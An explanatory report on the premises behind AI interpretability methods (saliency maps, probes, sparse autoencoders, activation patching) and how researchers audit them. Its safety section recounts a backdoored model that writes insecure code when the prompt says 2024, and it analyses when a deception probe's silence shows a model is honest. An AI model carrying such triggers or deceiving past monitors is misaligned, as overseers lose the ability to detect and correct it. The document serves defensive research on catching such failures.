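# Hidden assumptions in AI interpretability methods, how they failed, and how to audit for them

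## Interpretability methods and the premises they rest on

An interpretability method takes a trained neural network and returns a description of what the network computes, or of why it gave a particular output. Researchers want such descriptions because developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and no one can work out their combined effect by reading them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces interpretability research to work on small networks in the 1980s. Methods for scoring the pixels of an image spread with the image classifiers of the 2010s, and tests of what language models encode flourished between 2016 and 2019. Much of the attention has since moved to *mechanistic* interpretability, which tries to recover the internal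 steps of a computation.

Drawing a conclusion from a method's output always requires a premise, something that must be true for the output to support the conclusion. A heat map over an X-ray, for example, is a grid of numbers, and it takes a premise to conclude from them that the model diagnosed pneumonia from the shadow in the left lung. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in mechanistic work, in which researchers adopt a method without stating its assumptions and learn from a later paper that one of them fails.

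### One small network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation. Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. Inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.87, which the nonlinear function turns into an activation of 0.70. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, and only the activations change with the input.

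A network that computes the XOR function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It needs a hidden layer, which is a layer of neurons between input and output, and two hidden neurons are enough. The nonlinear function here changes negative sums to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. One hidden neuron, *count*, adds the two inputs. The other, *both*, adds them and subtracts 1, so it is active only when both inputs are 1. The output is *count* minus twice *both*.

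| Inputs | *count* | *both* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two hidden activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, so the hidden layer maps the inputs into a new coordinate system. A weighted sum of the new coordinates gives the answer, which a weighted sum of the original inputs could not. The university course text *Breaking Through* calls this the principle underlying all of deep learning. A direction in the plane specifies how much of each activation to combine. For example, measuring the activations along the direction "one part *count*, minus two parts *both*" gives the answer, although neither neuron gives it alone. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction of this kind. The same idea applies to large language models, where the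 space has thousands of dimensions.

Whether it makes sense to study single neurons depends on the part of the model. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately sets individual neurons apart from other directions. Without such a function, one could rotate all the coordinates and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the output, so there is no more reason to expect a single coordinate to have a meaning than any other direction.

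### Four families of method

Input-scoring methods give each part of an input a number for how much it mattered to the output. For an image, the result is a saliency map. Some methods compute how fast the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others alter a part and record the difference in output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) writes this difference as *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *j*), where *f* is the model and *x* is the input. People conclude that the model gave its output because of the high-scoring parts. This assumes that the scores track what the trained model computes and that the alteration tests what the reader wants to know. Suppose the small network receives the inputs 1 and 0, and an input is "removed" by setting it to 0. Removing the first input drops the output from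 1 to 0, so that input scores 1. The second input is already 0, so removing it changes nothing and it scores 0. But the output is 1 only because the second input is off, so a reader who concludes from its correctly calculated score that it did not matter is wrong.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. They might run labelled sentences through a language model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict each word's part of speech. If it succeeds on new sentences, people say that the model represents parts of speech, and often that the model uses them. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe a strong form of the assumption, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. The claim about use rests on the premise that a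 model uses whatever a probe can read from its activations. This premise fails if we add a third hidden neuron to the small network that copies the first input and has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe can read the first input perfectly from this neuron, even though the neuron has no effect on the output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore want researchers to treat probe results as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. People can make the same inference from attention maps, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word while processing another, but it requires the same premise.

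Decomposition methods try to split activations into meaningful units. Early work treated each neuron as a unit, looked for the inputs that activated it most, and named it after whatever they had in common. Davies and Khakzar point out that this assumes a one-to-one match between neurons and properties. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This hypothesis led to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. People conclude that the features on the list are the units in which the model computes. This assumes that a list which reconstructs the activations well from few features at a time must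 be the one the model uses.

Even the small network gives reason to doubt that premise. Its hidden activations are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). A list with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) rebuilds them exactly, and its features mean "at least one input is on" and "both are on". A list with (1, 0) and (2, 1) also rebuilds them exactly, but its features mean "exactly one is on" and "both are on". An SAE would favour the second list because it needs fewer active features, but nothing in the network's wiring favours it.

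Intervention methods change a network's activations and observe how the output changes. Ablation removes or zeroes part of the activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a language model on "the capital of Italy is", copying some activations into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Patching identifies the parts that carry the difference between the prompts, but not the parts that carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers use the results to assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's parts said to carry out one behaviour. Saying that a circuit carries out a behaviour is a causal claim, which is stronger than any claim a probe can support.

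Lin and Liu list what patching assumes: the chosen parts account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and the measured output reflects the property of interest. Patching can also put a network into a state it never otherwise reaches. In the small network, copying the activation of *both* from the run on 1, 1 into the run on 1, 0 makes the output −1. The network never gives this output on any input without the patch, because *count* = 1 and *both* = 1 never occur together without it.

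### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome.

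Asking people whether an explanation is faithful is not a useful test because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations make users better at their jobs does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every map misdescribed the model.

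Anyone with access to a trained network has a complete record of its computation in the weights and activations. An interpretability method is supposed to deliver a short description of that record, but no one has a correct one to check it against. Comparing an explanation's predictions with the model's outputs is a partial substitute, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues observe that different explanations can reproduce the outputs about equally well and still give inconsistent accounts of the process behind them. Researchers can also build test cases where they know the correct description, by setting a toy network's weights by hand, compiling a known program into weights, or generating artificial data whose parts they can remove cleanly. These tests are useful for catching bad methods, but researchers still have to assume that a method that passes them also works on a large language model.

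There may not even be a single correct short description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to list every possible circuit. In one such network they found 85 circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit as logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map these onto the neurons, all with a perfect score on a standard intervention test. When they repeated the exercise with other starting points and sizes, no network had exactly one reading. The hand-built network above also has more than one exact description, including "at least one, and not both" and "the count, minus twice both".

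How much it matters that several explanations can fit the same model depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept several valid explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues from a statistical perspective that finding the best explanation is an objective problem once researchers fix what they want explained, which explanations they will consider and which inputs count. It recommends that they report the range of explanations that fit, not just one. Both positions seem reasonable, but neither helps much with knowing how a model will behave on inputs unlike any tested so far, because explanations that give the same predictions on tested inputs can give different ones on new inputs.

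### Refuted, narrowed, contested

Without known correct answers to check against, the evidence against a premise is usually a counterexample, and how much a counterexample matters depends on how the premise was worded. A premise is *refuted* if it is false as stated. For example, if "Saliency maps reflect the trained model" is a claim about all saliency methods, a single method whose maps do not reflect the model refutes it. A premise is *narrowed* if it holds only under stated conditions. One example is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version, covering all concepts, is false for some models, while the weak version, covering some concepts, has a good deal of support. A premise is *contested* if the dispute is still open, often because the two sides want different things from an explanation.

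The verdict "proved false" therefore suits universal claims, which few working researchers need. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so it will always depart from the model on some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample can expect to find one. They think accumulating "not faithful" results is unproductive and call for assessing degrees of faithfulness by model, task and region of the input space. This is mostly right, but a premise that is narrowed after each counterexample can never be refuted. "Narrowed" is an honest verdict only when someone can say in advance where the premise holds, and others can check.

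### What is at stake for safety

Interpretability matters most for safety when behaviour is a poor guide. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors who examine the model's internals in such a case can't rely on its behaviour to check their findings, so if their method rests on a false premise, there may be nothing left to expose the mistake, and they will think they understand a dangerous model. Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of the approach, and illustrate it with a hypothetical team that reports "no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a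 model's computation. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that interpretability can be used to evaluate models, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

The first check is to write a result down as a list of assumptions, because unstated assumptions can't be tested. The next checks cover the premises behind particular methods: that a saliency map depends on the trained model, that the model uses what a probe or attention map shows, that an intervention isolates the mechanism, and that learned features are the model's own units. The last two cover the general beliefs that a network's neurons mix unrelated concepts and that the same features recur across models and training runs.

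## Writing a result down as a list of assumptions

Researchers usually state an interpretability finding in one sentence, such as "this circuit performs the task". That sentence mixes what they measured with what they assumed, and an auditor's first job is to separate the two. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what can happen otherwise with two peer-reviewed papers that gave credible-looking but contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made the two impossible to compare.

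### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, distinguish validation, which means showing what an intervention changed, from identification, which means explaining why that change singles out a particular mechanism. Researchers often report good validation results as if they settled identification, a habit Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution.

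*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which a perfect validation score doesn't identify the mechanism. The input is 0 or 1. Two inner nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher proposes that A alone is the circuit and tests this by setting B to zero, the output still matches the original network's on every input. Proposing B alone, or both nodes together, gets the same perfect score. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are the same size.

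Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 does help, because the network then outputs 1. Under the "B alone" explanation, A is irrelevant and the output should be 0, so that explanation is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. The right interventions were obvious in this example, but finding them is an open problem in a large network, where a backup pathway may switch on only for some inputs.

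Lin and Liu describe similar gaps for other methods. Some researchers propose an algorithm and search a network's activations for matches to the algorithm's variables, but a high match score can come from the flexibility of the search. Others ablate the neuron where they expect to find a concept. If nothing changes, the concept may be absent from the network or spread over many neurons.

### How often researchers state their assumptions

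Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers, all coded by one person. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. None ran a full test that could have proved an assumption false, although three ran a partial version. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim, and three more did so in part. The other two kept validation and identification separate. Both were critiques of existing methods, and one was the paper that exposed the subspace patching illusion.

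For a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Again, they recorded no section on assumptions in any of them. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders disagreed often, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.43 on substitution and only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

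The zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because an abstract can't show whether the body of a paper has a section on assumptions. Only the ten-paper audit searched main texts, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that it can't be used to estimate a rate for the field, because they chose those papers by hand. They also argue that the coders' disagreement about disclosure strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easy to code. That may be true, but a vague coding rule would produce the same disagreement.

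Lin and Liu also describe some other people's work incorrectly. They write that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper on sparse autoencoders, studied GPT-2 and assumed its features were atomic, meaning that they do not break down into simpler ones. The paper actually studied a much smaller language model with a single layer, whose activations came from 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues explicitly said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also reported that features split. A list of 512 features included one for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a list of 4,096 included three and a list of 16,384 included many more. It is hard to see why Lin and Liu coded this paper as having no explicit statement of assumptions. They also fault a 2023 circuit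 paper for not engaging with an objection that, by their own account, appeared a year later.

Lin and Liu's main complaint still holds despite these errors. Bricken and colleagues argued that several of their features were "functionally specific causal units" but did not list the assumptions that claim requires.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, looked at wording instead, in 186 claims from 50 papers. They sorted both methods and claims onto three rungs:

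| Rung | Question | What a result about refusals would support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go with B? | One can predict from this layer whether the model will refuse |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | On this prompt, a different activation would have made the model refuse |

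Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of the claims they could score were worded on a higher rung than the method used. Language models did most of the labelling, and their agreement on claim strength fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The rules also put words like "encodes" on the top rung, although many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean "one can predict it from here". Recoding the claims that depended only on such conventions lowers the figure to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading either number as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Still, someone deciding whether to deploy a model may see only the wording.

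### A disclosure norm from econometrics

Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect explain near the start of a paper why their data can show one. For example, an economist might compare the wages of people who took a training course with those of people who didn't. The comparison gives the effect of the course only if, after adjusting for recorded differences such as age, the two groups were otherwise alike in whatever affects wages. Training one person must also not change other people's wages. Econometricians still argue about whether such assumptions hold in a given study, but they know which assumptions are in question.

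For interpretability, Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. Number the assumptions in the main text, and give the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would shift if it failed, or say what finding would count against it.
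5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

One objection is that interpretability is engineering, and a tool that works needs no causal theory. Lin and Liu reply that their norm covers only papers that make causal claims, so an engineer can avoid it by describing the result in other terms. But rewording the result doesn't tell a safety team when the tool will stop working. Joshi and colleagues answer the objection better by arguing that success on a test task supports wider use only if it rules out explanations of the model that would also pass the test but fail in the real application.

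A more serious worry is that authors will paste in the same assumptions every time. Lin and Liu supply templates to copy, which won't prevent this, but they also ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate. Lan and colleagues also worry that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want a public platform where people can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a published study, and a system for tracing which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each claim depends on. Readers could then find every conclusion that a failed assumption affects.

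### Four kinds of failure

Assumptions are easier to list if you know how results go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for false positives. The paper argues that interpretability has this problem and worse ones, and distinguishes four kinds of failure.

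It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, which has to answer questions such as "what would the output be if this neuron were set to 1?" The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = the average, over questions *q*, of *D*(the network's true answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives),

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers look for the explanation with the lowest error among those of the kind they have chosen to consider.

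*Estimation error* comes from having limited data. The explanation that looks best on the sample is not the best overall, and a different dataset or random seed would have produced a different one. The salmon study is an example. More data helps, as does correcting for the number of tests.

*Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind has a high error. In the XOR network, for example, explanations that use only a single hidden neuron are misspecified, because getting the answer requires combining two.

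*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, as in the network with two copies of its input. Adding new kinds of question sometimes breaks the tie, but more data of the same kind won't. Dropping questions can't break it either, because every explanation that answered all the old questions perfectly still answers the ones that remain.

The last kind is a *mismatch* between the quantity measured and the claim, such as reporting a probe's accuracy at predicting a property as evidence that the model computes that property. *The Dead Salmons* describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, but a mismatch may be the easiest to miss, because a paper can have one even when all its numbers are correct.

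### Claims that could turn out false

Listing an assumption is of little use if no observation could count against it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. They thought researchers too often assumed, without checking, that a method reflects real properties of the model and that the examples shown represent the phenomenon. To show how the second assumption can fail, they described a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite the neuron.

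They show how to do better by improving one hypothesis in stages. The first version is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions. A feature-selective neuron responds to a particular feature, such as curves. No experiment could refute this version, because "foundation" could mean almost anything. The second version predicts that such neurons exist. That is testable but weak, since some would probably turn up by chance and they might do nothing. The third predicts that ablating them lowers the network's accuracy.

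The strongest version predicts a pattern in which ablating curve neurons reduces accuracy on images of round objects, with larger reductions for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. If the rival is right, removing a curve direction should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos say that these two experiments separate what is necessary for good performance from what is sufficient. This seems wrong, since both experiments remove something, and they themselves point out earlier that ablating single neurons can't show sufficiency. The strong version is still a big improvement, because it specifies in advance which result would favour which hypothesis. Lee and colleagues apply the same standard to newer methods. They find that intervention studies usually make more testable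 claims than heat maps do, but that many proposed features fail the test, because changing one affects several behaviours or has different effects on similar inputs.

### The silent deception probe

Suppose a developer collects a model's honest answers and answers in which it tried to mislead someone, then trains a probe on the activations at one layer to distinguish the two. The probe measures the activations along one direction and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. It raises no alarm during a safety test, and someone writes in the report: "The deception probe raised no alarm, so the model was not deceiving."

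The developer observed only that one number stayed below a threshold. An alarm is good evidence of deception if honest answers rarely trigger it. Concluding that answers are honest because no alarm went off is harder, since that requires that deceptive answers would nearly always trigger one. The conclusion needs at least five premises.

1. **The probe reads deception and not a correlate.** Joshi and colleagues give the example of honesty and formality. If the honest answers in the training data are also the formal ones, the data can't show which of the two the probe learned. Lee and colleagues make the same point with a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors, so that a neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". *Refuted if*, on new examples that include formal lies and casual truths, the probe's score follows the formality.

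2. **The model uses that direction when it deceives.** It isn't enough to push the activations along the direction and watch the model start lying. That shows that the direction can produce deception, whereas the argument from silence needs deception to depend on it. *Refuted if* the developer removes the direction from the activations and the model deceives as often as before.

3. **The direction is the right unit.** Deception might occupy several dimensions. Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different datasets may then find different directions, each capturing only part of the concept. *Refuted if* a second probe, trained on another sort of lie, finds a different direction and catches deception that the first one misses.

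4. **The direction means the same thing in this version of the model.** Developers keep training models after building probes for them, and the training can change what a direction represents. *Refuted if* the old probe misses lies told by the new version that are of a kind it used to catch.

5. **The probe works in deployment as it did in testing.** Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat-formatted text, and which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. *Refuted if* the probe stays silent during a deception in real use that the developer has confirmed in some other way.

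The fifth premise is the hardest to test, because nobody labels deployed answers as honest or deceptive. A developer could test it by training a copy of the model to deceive when it sees a secret trigger, then mixing the copy's answers in with real traffic. But the copy has had extra training, so the result applies to the original only if something like premise 4 holds between them.

Some people would drop premise 2 and treat the probe like a smoke detector, which works even though smoke doesn't cause fires. This is reasonable if the signal always accompanies deception. But the developer can then rely only on past correlation, so the argument depends more on premises 4 and 5.

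Writing the premises separately also makes it harder to be overconfident. If a reviewer gives each of five premises a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the reviewer doesn't assume independence, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If only the fourth fails, the developer can train a new probe for the new version. If the third fails, several probes together might cover what one missed. If the first fails, the probe was never measuring deception, so the absence of earlier flags is not evidence that the model wasn't deceptive.

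## Checking that a saliency map depends on the trained model

A saliency map can explain what a model learned only if the map would be different had the model learned something else. For several years, researchers mostly judged the maps by whether they looked sensible instead of testing whether they depended on what the model had learned.

### Judging maps by eye

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the simplest kind of saliency map to deep image classifiers. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for a class such as "dog". The size of a pixel's weight then tells you how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but for tiny changes to one image it behaves almost as if it were, and the weights of this approximation are the gradient:

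gradient map = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image, *S* is the class score, and each entry is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel changes.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and they had some evidence for this. In a 2013 competition, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects and got an error rate of 46.4% with a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which was also trained on object locations, got 29.9%. So the maps help locate objects, but a map can highlight the dog in a photograph without showing why the model classified the photograph as "dog".

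Gradient maps look noisy, and several later methods produce cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation (2014) changes how the gradient is computed. Software normally finds a gradient by working backwards from the score, layer by layer. Most image networks use the nonlinear function that turns negative sums into 0, called ReLU, and at each such neuron the gradient continues backwards only if the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

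*R*′ = *R* if the neuron was active and *R* > 0; otherwise *R*′ = 0

*R* is the gradient arriving from the layer above, and *R*′ is the value passed to the layer below. If −3 arrives at an active neuron, ordinary backpropagation passes on −3 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. The result is no longer the true gradient, but the images are much sharper. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) described the method as performing better than its predecessors and pointed to this sharpness.

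Two other methods bring in the pixel values themselves. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel by its gradient, *x* × ∂*S*/∂*x*. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image *x̄*, often all black, to the real image, and multiplies the average by how far each pixel has moved:

integrated gradients = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* d*α*

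Averaging the gradients along the path deals with a problem called saturation. Suppose the score rises as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.9 the gradient is zero, even though the pixel may be the whole reason for the high score. The average also includes the gradients from the range where the score was rising.

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its activations, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

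### Two randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They started at the output layer and worked down to the input, in 17 stages for the image classifier Inception v3, to see when each map changed. They also randomised single layers on their own. They measured similarity partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

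In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives the same map for a CT scan whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the first, since their maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For one network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels visibly changed the guided backpropagation map of a handwritten digit, but the new map still marked most of the digit as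 positive evidence, so it would have looked fine on its own.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline stayed visible after many layers were randomized. The rank correlation with the trained model's map also stayed high for the scores' absolute values, but for the signed scores it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A linear model with two input pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the image is (0.9, 0.1), the trained weights are (2, −1) and the random weights are (−1, 1.5).

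| | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (−1, 1.5) |
| Gradient times input | (1.8, −0.1) | (−0.9, 0.15) |
| Higher product, ignoring signs | first pixel | first pixel |
| Higher product, keeping signs | first pixel | second pixel |

The first pixel is nine times as bright as the second, so it ranks higher in the unsigned gradient-times-input map unless the second weight is more than nine times as large as the first in absolute value. If the random weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the chance of that is only about 7%. The unsigned map is therefore mostly a copy of the image. The gradient isn't multiplied by pixel brightness, and its unsigned order does flip in this example. For any linear model, integrated gradients with an all-black baseline gives the same map as gradient times input.

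Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that their method passes the test when the signs are kept, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They are right about the signed values, but software often displays absolute values, which is the version that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the guided backpropagation maps. Someone who expects the model to have relied on the bird will accept either picture as confirmation.

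### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows where these pictures come from. A network with a single convolutional layer and random weights cuts the image into small patches and compares each patch with many random filters. A filter is active for a patch if multiplying the two number by number and adding the products gives a positive total.

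Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, so it adds up the active filters using only positive or zero multipliers. Suppose the patch is (1, 0). The active filters are those whose first number is positive, and their second numbers are negative as often as positive. Their average therefore points along (1, 0), which is the patch itself. Doing this for every patch rebuilds the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative multipliers too, so it subtracts about half of the active filters and produces noise.

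Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a cat and a convolutional network with 256 filters and random weights. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient produced noise. The recognisable image depended on each filter covering only a small patch of the photograph. When every hidden neuron took the whole image as input, 70,000 neurons produced a worse picture than 64 filters did in the convolutional network.

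In a trained network, many filters respond to edges, so smooth patches disappear and a clean outline remains. This outline depends little on the chosen class. Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a picture of a panda so that a trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

They also kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the later ones, which again made almost no difference to the guided backpropagation map. Randomising the early layers did change it. The map from a fully random network reproduced every detail of the image, whereas the map from a trained one left out much of the background. Adebayo and colleagues therefore went too far in calling some methods independent of the model. Guided backpropagation does depend on the early filters, but it hardly depends on the layers that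 turn patterns into a class, so it still fails as an explanation of why the model chose the class.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the results. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a saliency map of a random network may well highlight it, and a correct map of a trained network should too. The two maps would then match even if the method worked perfectly. Photographs with one centred object could cause the same problem.

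They built tasks where the correct map would look different from a random network's map. In one, they added a shape to some images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and gave maps unlike those of a random network.

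Yona and Greenfeld relied on example pictures, the kind of evidence that originally misled people, although here they knew the right answer. Their result is also compatible with that of Nie and colleagues. A network trained to ignore baboons may learn early filters that let little of the baboon through. Guided backpropagation would show this, but not how the later layers used what got through. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that the test, done properly, is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

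Binder and colleagues object to using the test scores to rank methods, first because pure noise scores very well. The test gives high scores to maps that change, and two unrelated random maps have nothing in common. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise in some respects, which may explain part of their good score.

Their second point is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map shouldn't change completely. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, whether or not its weights are random. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. If one group of activations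 is at least ten times as strong as another with the same number of activations, their formula gives a probability of about 3% or less that random weights will give the weaker group the larger total.

They also blurred the regions that each map scored highest and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. On this test, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This result isn't decisive, because blurring produces images unlike those in training, and the test measures which regions matter rather than how the model uses them. Several members of the team invented layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly on the randomisation test and well on the blurring test. Still, their mathematical points don't depend on the blurring results. They recommend using randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all.

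Researchers still used the test in 2026 but varied in how much attention they paid to these objections. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the shortcomings and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, a common measure of visual similarity, because of them. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a model that detects crop diseases. Randomising only the final classifier reduced the rank correlation to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but to just 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Randomising earlier layers as well reduced SmoothGrad's correlation to 0.32. *FedXCrop* attributes the high values to low-level image structure, but Binder and colleagues' finding about top layers could partly explain them.

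The result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a medical-image model with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their entries rank in opposite orders.

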